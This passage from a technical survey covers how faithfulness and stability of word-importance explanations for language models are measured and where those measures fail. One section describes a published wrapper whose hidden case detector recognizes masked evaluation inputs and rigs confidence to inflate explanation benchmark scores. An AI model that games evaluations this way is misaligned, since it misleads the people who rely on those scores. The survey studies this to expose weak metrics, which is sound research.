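| f₁, several inputs matter | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| f₂, one input dominates | 0.35 | 0.90 |
| Either input enough | 0.325 | 0.60 |
| Both inputs needed | 0.65 | 0.925 |

The worst possible order for the "both needed" model scores 0.65 on comprehensiveness, and the best possible order for the "either enough" model scores 0.60. Comparing scores across the two models would rank the first model's worst explanation above the second model's best. Real models also differ in the scores they can reach. On one dataset, the highest attainable score averaged 0.3 for one language model and 0.8 for another.

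Their remedy is to rescale each score by its limits:

normalized AOPC = (AOPC − lowest) / (highest − lowest)

The true explanations of f₁ and f₂ now both get a comprehensiveness of 1 and a sufficiency of 0. Finding the exact limits requires trying all N! orders, about 479 million for 12 words, so Edin and colleagues use beam search for longer texts. Their search for the lowest limit is much like input reduction, but it masks words instead of deleting them and continues until every word is masked. A beam of five orders was enough on every dataset except a collection of news articles, which needed 1,000.

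For a single input and model, this rescaling can't change which of two attribution methods scores higher, because both scores go through the same formula. It can change the methods' average scores over many inputs and the ranking of models. Edin and colleagues list eleven published studies that compare AOPC across models and may therefore have reached misleading conclusions, including one by Chrysostomou and Aletras and one by Hase, Xie and Bansal on out-of-distribution inputs.

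### Text with most of its words missing

All these scores require running the model on text with words missing, which is out of distribution for a model trained on whole sentences. If confidence falls, the missing words may have been important, or the model may handle incomplete text badly.

There is more than one way to remove a word, and Hase and colleagues compared five:

| Method | What happens to a removed word |
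|---|---|
| Attention mask | It stays in place, but the model's attention mechanism ignores it |
| Mask token | A special placeholder replaces it |
| Zero vector | Zeros replace its embedding |
| Slice out | It disappears and the remaining words close up |
| Marginalize | A language model fills the gap with likely words, and the result combines the predictions for many fillings |

They trained ten copies each of BERT and RoBERTa, two pretrained language models, on SNLI and on sentences from film reviews. They then used several methods to remove a random 20%, 50% or 80% of the words and measured accuracy. Every method removed the same words, so they attributed any difference in accuracy between methods to how unlike the training data the resulting inputs were.

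The attention mask and the mask token worked best. On film reviews, BERT was up to 10.45 percentage points less accurate with zero vectors than with mask tokens. RoBERTa was up to 4.72 points less accurate on the same task when words were sliced out, as in input reduction, than with the attention mask. Marginalizing, which fills gaps with likely words, was regularly more than 10 points behind the best method. This is odd, because it should produce the most natural sentences. The new words may have changed the meaning, in which case accuracy is an imperfect measure of how unnatural an input is.

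Training on randomly blanked inputs, as Hase and colleagues propose, makes far more difference than the choice of method. It raised accuracy on blanked inputs by up to 22.9 points and nearly eliminated the differences between the methods they retested.

They then compared ways of finding explanations on ordinary models and on models trained with blanked inputs. Each explanation had a budget of about 1,000 runs through the model. Random search tries random sets of words and keeps the set with the best score. Parallel local search, their own method, starts from ten random sets, makes small changes to each and keeps the changes that improve the score. LIME and integrated gradients produce heatmaps, from which the researchers took the top words. They averaged sufficiency over explanations that kept 5%, 10%, 20% or 50% of the words, which for a 20-word sentence pair means between one word and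 ten. The SNLI results are in percentage points:

| Method | Sufficiency, ordinary model | Sufficiency, trained on blanked inputs | Comprehensiveness, ordinary model | Comprehensiveness, trained on blanked inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 43.8 | 32.9 | 34.0 | 43.2 |
| LIME | 20.0 | 27.1 | 82.2 | 75.3 |
| Random search | −1.5 | 15.4 | 87.4 | 84.6 |
| Parallel local search | −1.7 | 14.2 | 88.0 | 86.2 |

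On ordinary models, random search found fragments that left the model slightly more confident than the full sentence pair did. The reduction to "did" showed the same pattern, but here the model was pretrained and the search was much cruder. After the models were trained on blanked inputs, the best fragments random search found lowered confidence by about 15 points. Hase and colleagues explain that the scores are easier to optimize on unfamiliar text because fragments that push the model's confidence to 1 or 0 are easier to find.

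Edin and colleagues' objection applies here because the table compares different models, so it doesn't show that explanations became less faithful after the new training. But random search and parallel local search both look for the best attainable score, so their results are good evidence that the attainable score changed. The size of the change depends on the task. On the other four datasets, random search's sufficiency changed little, but its comprehensiveness got worse on all of them, by up to 24 points.

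Unfamiliar text seems to affect how some methods rank, as well as the size of their scores. The four methods in the table keep the same order under both kinds of training, but three other search methods had better sufficiency than LIME on the ordinary SNLI models and worse sufficiency on the retrained ones. One of the gaps on the retrained models was within the margin of error.

These experiments also differ from input reduction in which text they keep fixed. For SNLI, Hase and colleagues could remove words from both the premise and the hypothesis. For datasets that pair a question or claim with a document, they always kept the question or claim and removed words from the document. Their reading comprehension scores therefore measure which parts of the passage matter, not which words of the question.

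### What seeds and priors have to do with an explanation

Hase and colleagues concede that when a single trained model's confidence falls on text with words blanked out, removing the words caused the fall. To ask what the model would have done if such text had been familiar is to ask about a different model, trained on different data.

They object that the resulting explanation may reflect accidents instead of what the model learned. These accidents can come from the random seed, which determines the initial weights and the order of the training examples, or from the model's prior, meaning the tendencies built in by its design and settings. Sufficiency and comprehensiveness have the same problem, since they also depend on how the model responds to blanked text.

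Hase and colleagues call such explanations "socially misaligned", a term they take from Jacovi and Goldberg. Such an explanation can accurately describe the model's behavior and still mislead the person reading it.

This objection matters less when the goal is to audit one particular model. A company that has deployed a model has also deployed the quirks that come from its random seed, and an auditor may want to know that "did" is enough to get a confident answer from it. The objection is stronger against the claim that "did" explains the answer to the full question, or that it shows what question-answering models learn from SQuAD. Training on blanked inputs reduces the problem, but Hase and colleagues don't guarantee that it removes all influence of the seed and the prior.

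### Better scores for the same explanations

If a model's behavior on blanked text is largely separate from its behavior on whole text, someone could change one without changing the other. *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues, 2023) does this by putting an ordinary classifier in a wrapper that contains a second model, the case detector. The case detector detects whether an input is a whole text, only the words of an explanation, or a text with those words removed. For the two kinds of altered text, it also predicts the label that the classifier gave the original.

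If the input looks whole, the wrapper returns the classifier's usual prediction. It sets confidence in the predicted label to 1 if the input looks like an explanation on its own, and to 0 if it looks like a text without its explanation. Suppose the classifier is 0.7 confident that "I like this movie. The acting is great." is positive, and 0.4 confident after the explanation's words are removed. The explanation's comprehensiveness is 0.7 − 0.4 = 0.3 without the wrapper and 0.7 − 0 = 0.7 with it.

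Hsia and colleagues tested this on ERASER's datasets, counting the top 10% of words as the explanation. These are the results for film reviews, with their sufficiency scores reversed so that lower is better:

| Explanation method | Comprehensiveness, before → after | Sufficiency, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.18 → 0.89 | 0.11 → 0.09 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.26 → 0.83 | 0.08 → 0.09 |
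| LIME | 0.38 → 0.82 | 0.01 → 0.00 |
| Random words | 0.01 → 0.65 | 0.06 → −0.12 |

The predictions on whole reviews were equally accurate with and without the wrapper, and the highlighted words were the same. Random words in the wrapped model had higher comprehensiveness than LIME in the unwrapped one. (The paper lists identical figures for random words on another dataset, BoolQ, so one of those rows may be a copying error.)

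Sufficiency hardly changed for the three real methods. It had little room to improve because the classifier was already 85.8% confident on average when it got only an explanation's words. Comprehensiveness had a lot of room to improve because the classifier was still 77.7% confident when it got only the other words. The wrapped scores fell short of the maximum mainly because the case detector made mistakes.

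This shows that a high score doesn't establish that an explanation is faithful, especially if the people reporting the score also control the model. A leaderboard that ranks models by these scores would be easy to game. The scores may still be useful for comparing two heatmaps of the same ordinary classifier, which has no detector inside it. They are arguably even correct for the wrapped model, because its confidence does drop sharply when the highlighted words are missing. That defense relies on a point Hase and colleagues concede, that a model's response to strange text still counts as its behavior.

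Even without an adversary, training can change a model's behavior on fragments while barely affecting its accuracy on full inputs, as the entropy fine-tuning by Feng and colleagues did.

Hsia and colleagues also gamed EVAL-X, a metric designed to be harder to fool. It uses a separate evaluator, trained on randomly masked texts with their correct labels, to predict the label from an explanation's words. This is meant to catch explanations that merely encode the prediction, such as a period for "positive" and a comma for "negative". For each review, Hsia and colleagues took the classifier's prediction and highlighted the ten words most typical of that label in the training data, without checking which words the classifier had used. The evaluator was right 83.7% of the time from those ten words, close enough to the classifier's 92.5% on full reviews to pass the test.

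### Repairs and what they cost

The cheapest repair is to report a random baseline next to every score. Chrysostomou and Aletras demonstrated its value by testing BERT classifiers on whole reviews from sources they hadn't trained on. They expected explanations to become less faithful on unfamiliar sources, but the scores often went up. For a model trained on Yelp reviews, the normalized comprehensiveness of DeepLIFT, a gradient-based method, was:

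| Test reviews | DeepLIFT | Random words | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp | 0.16 | 0.12 | 0.04 |
| Short film-review sentences | 0.21 | 0.17 | 0.04 |
| Long film reviews | 0.23 | 0.19 | 0.04 |

Subtracting the random score removes the apparent improvement. In some other combinations, random words scored higher than real methods. For a model trained on reviews of musical instruments and tested on reviews of groceries, random words scored 0.27, DeepLIFT 0.25 and attention weights 0.22. Chrysostomou and Aletras recommend using a method on unfamiliar sources only if it scores higher than the random baseline. This check takes a few extra runs and applies to any model. But the random words come from the same kind of broken text, so the baseline can reveal a problem with the scores without fixing it.

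The matching baseline for a reduced input is a random set of the same number of words from the same question. Input reduction tries many sets of words, so a much stricter comparison would be with random search, which keeps the best of several hundred random sets. On SNLI, Hase and colleagues found that random search came within about a tenth of a point of the best sufficiency they measured on ordinary models.

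Another fix is to score the explanation on a modified copy of the model. *F-Fidelity* (Zheng, Shirani and colleagues, 2024) fine-tunes a copy on inputs with random parts removed, up to a fixed share of each input. To score an explanation, it removes a random selection of the explanation's parts, never more than that share, so the copy only receives inputs like those it was trained on. It measures the change in accuracy, not confidence.

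Zheng and colleagues tested F-Fidelity by replacing more and more of a reasonable explanation with random noise. They assumed that more noise makes an explanation worse, which gave them a correct ranking to compare scores against. The ordinary deletion score ranked one set of image explanations largely backwards, with a rank correlation of 0.81, where −1 would have been perfect, while F-Fidelity reached −0.60. On text, the ordinary score was already almost perfect, both for film-review sentences and for yes-or-no questions about passages. Zheng and colleagues conclude that language models are fairly robust to missing words and recommend simpler scores for many language tasks.

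That is the best evidence against the out-of-distribution objection for text, but the test was easy. A score that can distinguish a real heatmap from a half-random one may still rank two real methods incorrectly, and on SNLI the ranking of several methods relative to LIME reversed when the training changed. F-Fidelity also scores a fine-tuned copy of the model, so the result may not apply to the original if fine-tuning changed how the copy uses words.

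Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2023), in *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models*, avoid the need for a copy by training the model that people will use on masked text. They fine-tune RoBERTa with half of each training batch left whole and a random share, from none to all, of each text in the other half masked. Hase and colleagues train on only a few fixed shares. Averaged over 16 datasets, Madsen and colleagues' training did not reduce accuracy on whole texts.

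Madsen and colleagues then check whether masked test inputs are now familiar to the model. They record the range of the model's internal representations on masked validation texts and test statistically whether other inputs fall outside that range. The test can detect unfamiliar inputs, but passing it doesn't prove that an input is familiar. Masked inputs passed consistently only after the special training, and even then fully masked texts failed on a few datasets.

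To score an attribution method, they mask the most important words in stages, recompute the importance scores after each stage, and compare the model's performance with its performance when random words are masked. The score is the area between the two curves. Higher is better, and a negative score means that the method finds important words less well than chance. On film-review sentences, the results were:

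| Method | Area between the curves (%) |
|---|---|
| Beam search for the best masking order | 56.4 |
| Leave-one-out | 51.6 |
| Integrated gradients | 31.8 |
| Length of the gradient | 12.2 |
| Embedding multiplied by gradient | −3.7 |

The last method is essentially the gradient estimate, which matched an exhaustive search in the 2018 models of Feng and colleagues. In this RoBERTa model, the estimate did worse than chance while leave-one-out did very well, so the two methods must have ranked words quite differently. The estimate did better on a synthetic question-answering task, but its score of 19.7 was still well below leave-one-out's 40.2. Anyone running input reduction on a newer model should therefore use exact scores, or at least check the estimate against them.

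The main drawback is that the model has to be trained this way from the start. Fine-tuning took up to about twice as many passes through the data and was sometimes unstable on two synthetic tasks. The method also requires a model that already has a mask token, which most text-generating models lack. Because masked text is out-of-distribution for an ordinary model, Madsen and colleagues had no valid way to measure whether their training had made explanations more faithful.

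None of this would stop a wrapper like the one Hsia and colleagues built, because a case detector can recognize masked text whether or not the classifier has trained on it. Training a classifier on masked text makes the scores more meaningful if its developers were honest, but readers still have to trust that they were.

### Scoring explanations of generated text

Zhao and Shan adapted sufficiency and comprehensiveness to text-generating models, which assign a probability to every token in their vocabulary at every step, rather than to a classifier's handful of labels. They use "soft" scores, which don't need a cutoff between important and unimportant words. They scale each word's attribution score to between 0 and 1 and treat it as the probability of keeping that word. A word with a score of 0.8 keeps its embedding 80% of the time, and zeros replace the embedding the other 20%.

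The model then predicts the next token from the altered prompt. Let Δ be the distance between its new probabilities for the whole vocabulary and its original ones, and Δ₀ the distance when zeros replace the entire prompt. Then

soft sufficiency = (Δ₀ − Δ) / Δ₀

with negative values set to zero. Higher is better here, because a high value means that the kept words preserve most of the original prediction. Soft comprehensiveness removes words with the same probabilities and equals Δ / Δ₀ for the resulting prompt, so higher is better again.

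Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, found a basic flaw in these scores. The average attribution score determines how much of the prompt survives. A method that gives high scores to everything keeps more words, and a prompt with more words naturally produces a prediction closer to the original. With a Llama model on film reviews, the results included:

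| Method | Average number of words kept | Soft sufficiency (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | 17 | 0.052 |
| Integrated gradients | 18 | 0.089 |
| Random | 80 | 0.132 |
| Grad-ELLM | 62 | 0.138 |

Huang and Chan's own method, Grad-ELLM, combines gradients with attention. Random importance ranked second among the eight methods they compared using the original score.

Their correction makes every method keep the same expected share of the prompt, π. They raise all of a method's scores to a power α, chosen so that the average becomes π. For example, a two-word prompt with scores of 0.64 and 0.16 has an average score of 0.4. If π is 60%, α is ½. The scores become 0.8 and 0.4, which average 0.6, and the first word still ranks above the second. Huang and Chan repeat this for values of π from 0.05 to 0.95 and report the area under the resulting curve. For longer outputs, they do this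 at every fifth generated token and average the results.

ERASER's scores included a version of this control from the beginning, since every method kept the same percentage of words. Input reduction lacks this control because it leaves inputs of different lengths. Comparing the sufficiency of a two-word question with that of a five-word question therefore has the same flaw as the uncorrected soft scores.

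With the correction, random importance had the lowest average soft sufficiency on both models in the main comparison, Llama and Mistral (7 to 8 billion parameters each). No real method was consistently best. Grad-ELLM had the highest average comprehensiveness on both models, but on one of them it scored only 0.520, against 0.499 for random importance. Random importance still had higher comprehensiveness than some established methods.

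Huang and Chan also report that most methods beat random importance scores only when more than about half of the prompt is kept. They can't tell whether the models need more context to do the task at all or whether the methods put the top few words in the wrong order. A reduced question typically keeps about a fifth of its words, well below half. Huang and Chan didn't test input reduction, but their results give little reason to expect that a heatmap's top one or two words will preserve a large model's prediction.

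The correction does not resolve the out-of-distribution objection, as Huang and Chan acknowledge, because a prompt with zeros in place of some words is still unlike ordinary text. Hase and colleagues also found zero vectors to be among the weaker ways of removing words from BERT's input.

Shilpika, Graziani and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models*, avoid both blanks and deletions. Theirs is a way of producing importance scores, not of grading them. For a prompt p and a response R, the score of the token at position i is

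Aᵢ = log [ P(R | p) / P(R | p with token i unknown) ]

The lower probability is a weighted average of the response's probability over every vocabulary token that could have occupied position i. Each token's weight is the probability the model assigns it at that position, given the rest of the prompt. If the response has a probability of 0.6 with the original token and 0.15 on average with the alternatives, the score is log(0.6/0.15) = log 4, or about 1.39.

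The prompt keeps its length, and implausible replacements get little weight, so the model mostly processes plausible text. The calculation requires the model's token probabilities, so it usually has to be done with a locally run model. It also scores one token at a time. Like leave-one-out, it can therefore give two words scores near zero when either one is enough to produce the response.

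## How stable are these explanations?

An explanation is stable if it changes little when something else changes slightly. A user might replace one word of the input with a synonym, or a developer might train the same network on the same data with a different random seed. The model can also change (BERT instead of an LSTM), as can the attribution method (LIME instead of integrated gradients).

The meaning of a change in an explanation depends on what else changed. Two models may rely on different words, so faithful explanations of them should differ, as they did for the beer-review networks that Carter and colleagues compared. Two attribution methods may disagree because they define importance differently. When an explanation changes after a new training run or a trivial edit to the input, the change is harder to interpret, because the prediction often stays the same and people expect the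 reason to stay the same too.

### Comparing two explanations

Suppose two explanations of a model's answer to "What color is the flower?" give the words these invented scores:

| Word | First score | Rank | Second score | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What | 0.10 | 4 | 0.20 | 2 |
| color | 0.40 | 1 | 0.15 | 3 |
| is | 0.05 | 5 | 0.05 | 5 |
| the | 0.15 | 3 | 0.10 | 4 |
| flower | 0.30 | 2 | 0.50 | 1 |

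Top-k overlap is the share of the k highest-scoring words that the two explanations have in common. With k = 2, the top words are "color" and "flower" in one and "flower" and "What" in the other, so the overlap is ½. Jaccard similarity divides the number of shared words by the number of distinct words across both sets, which gives ⅓.

Rank correlation uses the whole ranking. Spearman's version is

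ρ = 1 − 6 Σ dᵢ² / (n(n² − 1))

where dᵢ is the difference between a word's two ranks and n is the number of words. The squared differences here add up to 10, so ρ = 1 − 60/120 = 0.5. Kendall's version, τ, takes every pair of words and checks whether both explanations put them in the same order. They agree on 7 of the 10 pairs and disagree on 3, so τ = (7 − 3)/10 = 0.4.

Generalized Jaccard similarity uses the scores themselves, which can't be negative. For two lists of scores a and b,

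J(a, b) = Σ min(aᵢ, bᵢ) / Σ max(aᵢ, bᵢ)

In the example this is 0.70/1.30, or about 0.54. The same formula works for reduced inputs, including those that repeat a word, if word counts replace the scores. For instance, "Did" and "did practice Super" have a similarity of ⅓.

Most studies compare ranks because scores from different methods are in different units. In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists who use such methods at work, and 24 of them said the raw values weren't directly comparable.

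These measures also have different chance levels. On average, two random rankings have a correlation of 0, but their top halves overlap by 50%. For a long text, the Jaccard similarity of two random top quarters is about 0.14.

### One deletion rearranges the heatmap

Feng and colleagues distinguish first-order sensitivity, which is how much a model's output changes when its input changes slightly, from second-order sensitivity, which is how much the importance scores change.

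For leave-one-out importance, a short calculation connects the two. Let f(x) be the model's confidence in its original prediction, and let x₋A, x₋B and x₋AB be the input without word A, without word B and without both. When B is deleted, the importance of A changes by

[f(x₋B) − f(x₋AB)] − [f(x) − f(x₋A)]

Swapping A and B doesn't change this expression's value, so deleting B changes A's importance exactly as much as deleting A changes B's. In a linear model the value is always zero. The counterpart for gradients is the Hessian, a table of second derivatives, which measure how the slope for each input number changes as each of the others changes.

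Feng and colleagues illustrate second-order sensitivity with a SQuAD passage about a contest sponsored by QuickBooks, in which Death Wish Coffee won a free 30-second commercial. The question is "What company won free advertisement due to QuickBooks contest?" Input reduction first deletes "contest". In the shortened question, leave-one-out ranks "advertisement" most important and "QuickBooks" least important. Reduction therefore deletes "QuickBooks", leaving "What company won free advertisement due to?" Leave-one-out now ranks "advertisement" least important, so reduction deletes it next.

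No approximation is to blame, because these are leave-one-out scores. Invented numbers show how the reversal can happen:

| Words present | Confidence |
|---|---|
| "advertisement" and "QuickBooks" | 0.9 |
| "advertisement" only | 0.9 |
| "QuickBooks" only | 0.5 |
| Neither | 0.9 |

The importance of "advertisement" is 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4 when "QuickBooks" is present and 0.9 − 0.9 = 0 when it is absent. This may be because "QuickBooks" without "advertisement" makes a different answer more likely. More generally, Feng and colleagues argue that a heatmap suggests a weighted sum of words, which is misleading when the model combines words nonlinearly.

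Researchers already knew that heatmaps of images could be fragile. Ghorbani, Abid and Zou had altered images so that the highlighted regions moved while the prediction stayed the same. They searched for alterations that did this, whereas input reduction only deletes whichever word seems to matter least.

### Does unstable mean unfaithful?

An unstable explanation can be accurate every time. When either of two words is enough for a prediction, deleting one raises the other's leave-one-out importance, and a method that gave the remaining word the same score before and after would be wrong about one of the inputs. (This is the reverse of the QuickBooks pattern, where deleting one word made the other less important, so redundant evidence can't be the explanation there.)

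Stability doesn't establish faithfulness either. If we ranked the words of every question alphabetically, deleting a word would never change the order of the others, but we would learn nothing about the model from the ranking.

Sometimes the instability comes from the method. LIME scores words using copies of the text with words randomly removed, so its scores depend on which copies it draws and how many. In *Are Your Explanations Reliable?*, Burger, Chen and Le (2023) varied only the number of copies, from 1,000 to 7,000, for the same text and model. The explanations were on average 71.5% similar to those made from the default 5,000 copies for IMDB film reviews, and 82% to 84% similar on two other datasets. These differences carry no information about the model. They are avoidable for short questions, because a ten-word question has only 1,024 possible copies and LIME could use them all.

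The gradient estimate, which multiplies the slope by the input, can also change when every input is shifted by a constant, even if the model's outputs stay the same. Suppose a model outputs its input, f(x) = x. At x = 2 the slope is 1, so the estimate is 2 × 1 = 2. If we add 10 to every input and have the model subtract 10 first, the same example becomes x = 12. The output is still 2 and the slope is still 1, but the estimate is now 12. *Order in the Court* (Neely, Schouten and colleagues, 2021) cites an image study by Kindermans and colleagues that found this kind of problem in several methods. The explanation therefore depends on an arbitrary choice about how to store the data. This is so even if one defends the estimate as measuring the effect of setting the input to zero, because zero stands for something else after the shift.

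Tang, Chen and Ji (2022), in *Identifying the Source of Vulnerability in Explanation Discrepancy*, examined whether the model or the explanation method causes more of the instability. They added random noise either to the word embeddings, where it passes through the model, or to the model's output probabilities, where it reaches only the explanation method. They tested LIME and two methods based on Shapley values with three kinds of network. Increasing the noise in the embeddings changed the word rankings more, while noise in the outputs hardly changed them. They conclude that the model is probably the main source of the instability.

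That test may have been too lenient. If Tang and colleagues drew the output noise once per explanation, it would shift and rescale all the probabilities alike, which normally leaves LIME's ranking unchanged. If they drew it separately for each copy, LIME's fit would average much of it out. Either way, the test would not measure the effect of choosing copies at random, which Burger and colleagues found to matter.

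### Replacing words with synonyms

Yin, Shi and colleagues (2021), in *On the Sensitivity and Stability of Model Interpretations in NLP*, tested how much a ranking of word importance can change when the text keeps roughly the same meaning. They replaced a limited number of words with synonyms, keeping the model's score for its prediction within a set distance of the original score. Among these versions, they searched for the one whose ranking differed most from the original ranking. They measured stability as the Spearman correlation between these two rankings, which is close to a worst-case measure. They used 200 texts from each of three datasets and averaged the results over three training runs.

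These are some of their results for BERT, along with comprehensiveness on the film reviews. Higher is better in every column.

| Method | Comprehensiveness, film reviews | Stability, film reviews | Stability, Yelp | Stability, news |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length of the gradient | 0.371 | 0.850 | 0.798 | 0.843 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.420 | 0.729 | 0.793 | 0.761 |
| Replacing one word at a time | 0.498 | 0.604 | 0.662 | 0.609 |
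| LIME | 0.562 | 0.458 | 0.002 | 0.115 |
| Embedding multiplied by gradient | 0.257 | 0.336 | 0.559 | 0.390 |
| Random scores | 0.202 | −0.343 | −0.254 | −0.392 |

On film reviews, ranking the first four methods by comprehensiveness gives the opposite order to ranking them by stability. LIME has the best comprehensiveness and the gradient's length has the best stability, so choosing a method by one measure can mean a worse score on the other. Embedding multiplied by gradient, the estimate that guided the original input reduction experiments, does poorly on both. It was much more stable in an LSTM, at 0.692 on film reviews, which is another reason not to assume that what worked in the 2018 models works in newer ones.

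Random rankings score below zero because the search picks the worst of many rankings. The same effect probably lowers LIME's scores, since its rankings vary from run to run even when no words are replaced with synonyms. Yin and colleagues leave open whether the model or the explanation method is responsible for low scores.

Sinha, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Perturbing Inputs for Fragile Interpretations in Deep Natural Language Processing*, ran a similar attack but allowed up to half of the words to change. They started with the words that mattered most to the prediction, replaced them with near-synonyms and kept the versions that changed the explanation most without changing the predicted label. For integrated gradients on DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, the results on film reviews included:

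| Share of words replaced | Correlation, chosen to disrupt | Correlation, chosen at random |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 10% | 0.65 | 0.80 |
| 20% to 30% | 0.42 | 0.59 |
| 40% to 50% | 0.31 | 0.47 |

The random column matters most for ordinary users, who aren't trying to fool anyone. Replacing less than a tenth of the words at random lowered the correlation from 1 to 0.80. Choosing the replacements to disrupt the explanation lowered it further, but by less than 0.20. All these averages are somewhat too high because Sinha and colleagues counted negative correlations as zero.

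However, the model's output can differ between the two texts. In one of their examples, "a sometimes tedious film" becomes "a occasionally exasperating flick". The prediction is still negative, but confidence in it falls from 0.98 to 0.57. A faithful explanation might well change when confidence falls that much. Yin and colleagues exclude such cases by limiting how much the model's score can change.

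Burger and colleagues add that replacing the most important words naturally changes an explanation, and that Sinha and colleagues gave LIME only 500 altered copies of each text, which exaggerates its instability. The attack by Burger and colleagues does not change the top-ranked words. In a patient's description of symptoms, they changed "gets worse" to "becomes worse" and "regularly" to "consistently". The model still predicted peptic ulcers, but "joint", from the patient's complaint of joint pain, fell from third to eleventh in LIME's ranking. This is better evidence that LIME is unstable, because neither edit changed the mention of joint pain.

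### Training the same model twice

In *On the Lack of Robust Interpretability of Neural Text Classifiers*, Zafar, Donini and colleagues (2021) trained pairs of classifiers that differed only in the random starting values of the layers added on top of a pretrained model. For texts on which both classifiers made the same prediction, they used Jaccard similarity to compare the 25% of words ranked most important for each classifier. They also compared each trained classifier with a copy whose added layers they had reset to random values. The figures below are percentages averaged over four models and four datasets. SmoothGrad averages gradients over noisy copies of the input, and KernelSHAP estimates Shapley values by removing random sets of words.

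| Method | Two trained classifiers | Trained classifier and its reset copy |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the gradient | 68 | 69 |
| SmoothGrad | 67 | 64 |
| Integrated gradients | 56 | 50 |
| KernelSHAP | 65 | 29 |

The values in the first column are well above the 14% expected by chance, but two almost equivalent classifiers still highlight noticeably different words. For integrated gradients, the values range from 35% to 82% depending on the model and dataset.

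The second column is more troubling because the length of the gradient gives nearly the same top words whether the layers that make the decision are trained or reset. Some overlap is reasonable, since the reset copy kept the rest of the trained classifier. But this method was also very stable under synonym swaps, and that stability may partly come from features of the words that have little to do with the prediction. KernelSHAP separates the trained classifier from the reset one much better.

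Zafar and colleagues suggest redundancy as one cause of the differences between training runs. If several words in a review praise the film, two classifiers can learn to rely on different ones. Another possible cause, based on Hase and colleagues' argument about random seeds, is that KernelSHAP relies on the model's response to text with words missing. Scoring larger units of text may help with either problem. *More Than Words* (2021) reports that SHAP scores for whole sentences were more stable than scores for single tokens in 8 of 12 comparisons between models with different starting values.

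Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, proved that no ranking of features can be faithful, stable and complete at once when features are redundant. If two features are closely correlated, one good model may rely more on the first and another good model more on the second. A faithful ranking must then order the features differently for each model, but a stable ranking must use the same order for both. A ranking can avoid this conflict by leaving the two features unordered, but then it is not complete.

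The theorem is about a feature's importance across a whole dataset, such as income in a set of loan applications, not the importance of words in one question. But the same argument works for a single input if two equally good models rank "color" and "flower" in opposite orders. Caraker and colleagues propose averaging scores over many trained models and reporting a tie where the order keeps flipping. This gives a stable account of what such models tend to do, but someone auditing one deployed model would still need that model's own ranking.

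### Disagreement between methods

Different methods can also give very different explanations of the same prediction. Neely and colleagues applied several methods to the predictions of an LSTM and DistilBERT on 500 test examples from each of five datasets. The table lists the average Kendall correlation for two pairs of methods.

| Methods compared | Film reviews, LSTM | Film reviews, DistilBERT | SNLI, LSTM | SNLI, DistilBERT |
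|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME and integrated gradients | 0.50 | 0.29 | 0.27 | 0.15 |
| Integrated gradients and DeepLIFT | 0.87 | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.10 |

Ignoring ties, a Kendall correlation of 0.15 means that two methods put about 58% of word pairs in the same order, compared with 50% by chance. Agreement was generally lower for DistilBERT than for the LSTM. It was also lower for tasks with two-part inputs than for tasks with single texts, though mostly in the LSTM.

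Neely and colleagues argue that disagreement between these methods doesn't show that most of them are unfaithful. A ranking captures only part of a model's behavior, so several different rankings may be equally faithful. If two words together indicate a contradiction, for example, there may be no right answer about which comes first. Neely and colleagues therefore object to treating agreement with an established method as evidence that a new one works, as some researchers have done. For the same reason, a user who sees only one heatmap shouldn't read much into the order of its words.

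Krishna and colleagues found similar disagreement among six methods on an LSTM that sorts news articles by topic. For most pairs of methods, less than 10% of the top 11 words were the same and had the same rank in both explanations. Some pairs shared many more of these words when rank was ignored, up to 61% for the gradient and the gradient multiplied by the input.

The methods disagreed less when there were fewer parts to rank. LIME and KernelSHAP had a rank correlation of 0.90 on photographs divided into large segments, while KernelSHAP's correlation with other methods on the news articles was mostly between 0.2 and 0.4.

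This is a practical problem, since 21 of the 25 data scientists interviewed said they often ran into such disagreements. In a separate online study, Krishna and colleagues asked people how they decide which explanation to trust. In 86% of responses, participants either relied on an arbitrary rule, such as choosing a favorite method, or didn't know what to do.

### Stability in text-generating models

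Redundancy is a bigger problem in prompts for language models, which often contain repeated information. In *Context Dependence and Reliability in Autoregressive Language Models*, Sengupta, Pandey and colleagues (2026) propose RISE, a score for whole parts of a prompt, such as a retrieved passage or the question. It measures how much information a part provides about the model's next token beyond what the rest of the prompt provides. They tested it with GPT-2 on SQuAD, adding duplicated or paraphrased text that left the answer unchanged.

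RISE's rank correlation across these changes was 0.31, compared with 0.81 for removal and 0.68 for attention, although the abstract calls RISE more stable than methods that remove parts of the prompt. Sengupta and colleagues argue that the high correlation for removal is misleading. In one example, removal gave 92% of the credit to the question and almost none to the passages, because the model can't answer without a question. A ranking that always puts the question first will be stable, but it doesn't show which passage the model used.

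That criticism is fair, but RISE also handles redundancy badly. If a prompt contains two copies of a passage, each copy scores zero because the other already provides its information. Leave-one-out fails in the same way when either of two words is enough on its own. The paper also states that adding redundant text leaves the scores of the original parts unchanged, which can't be true if copying a passage reduces its score to zero. The duplication test used only 20 examples, so its results are preliminary.

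Pramanik, Bastian and colleagues (2026), in *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)*, add second-order terms to the importance score itself. For each token i in a prompt, their score is

Mᵢ × (βSᵢ + γIᵢ)

Mᵢ estimates how much information flows from the token to the predicted token through the model's attention layers. Sᵢ uses the Hessian to measure curvature, so it can detect a token that has zero slope but affects the output after a larger change. Iᵢ is the change in the model's predicted probabilities when a mask replaces the token. The weights β and γ were both 0.5 in the main experiments.

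In the formula for Sᵢ, the second-order term uses only the part of the Hessian that relates a token's embedding to itself. It omits the parts that relate one token to another, which would show how deleting "QuickBooks" affects "advertisement", so it doesn't measure second-order sensitivity in the sense of that example.

Pramanik and colleagues tested HETA for both faithfulness and stability. It scored far above the alternatives on faithfulness. Its soft comprehensiveness was 9.2 with GPT-J on questions about why characters in stories act as they do, while the next best method scored 1.89. But Huang and Chan found that a method can do well on these soft metrics by giving everything a high score.

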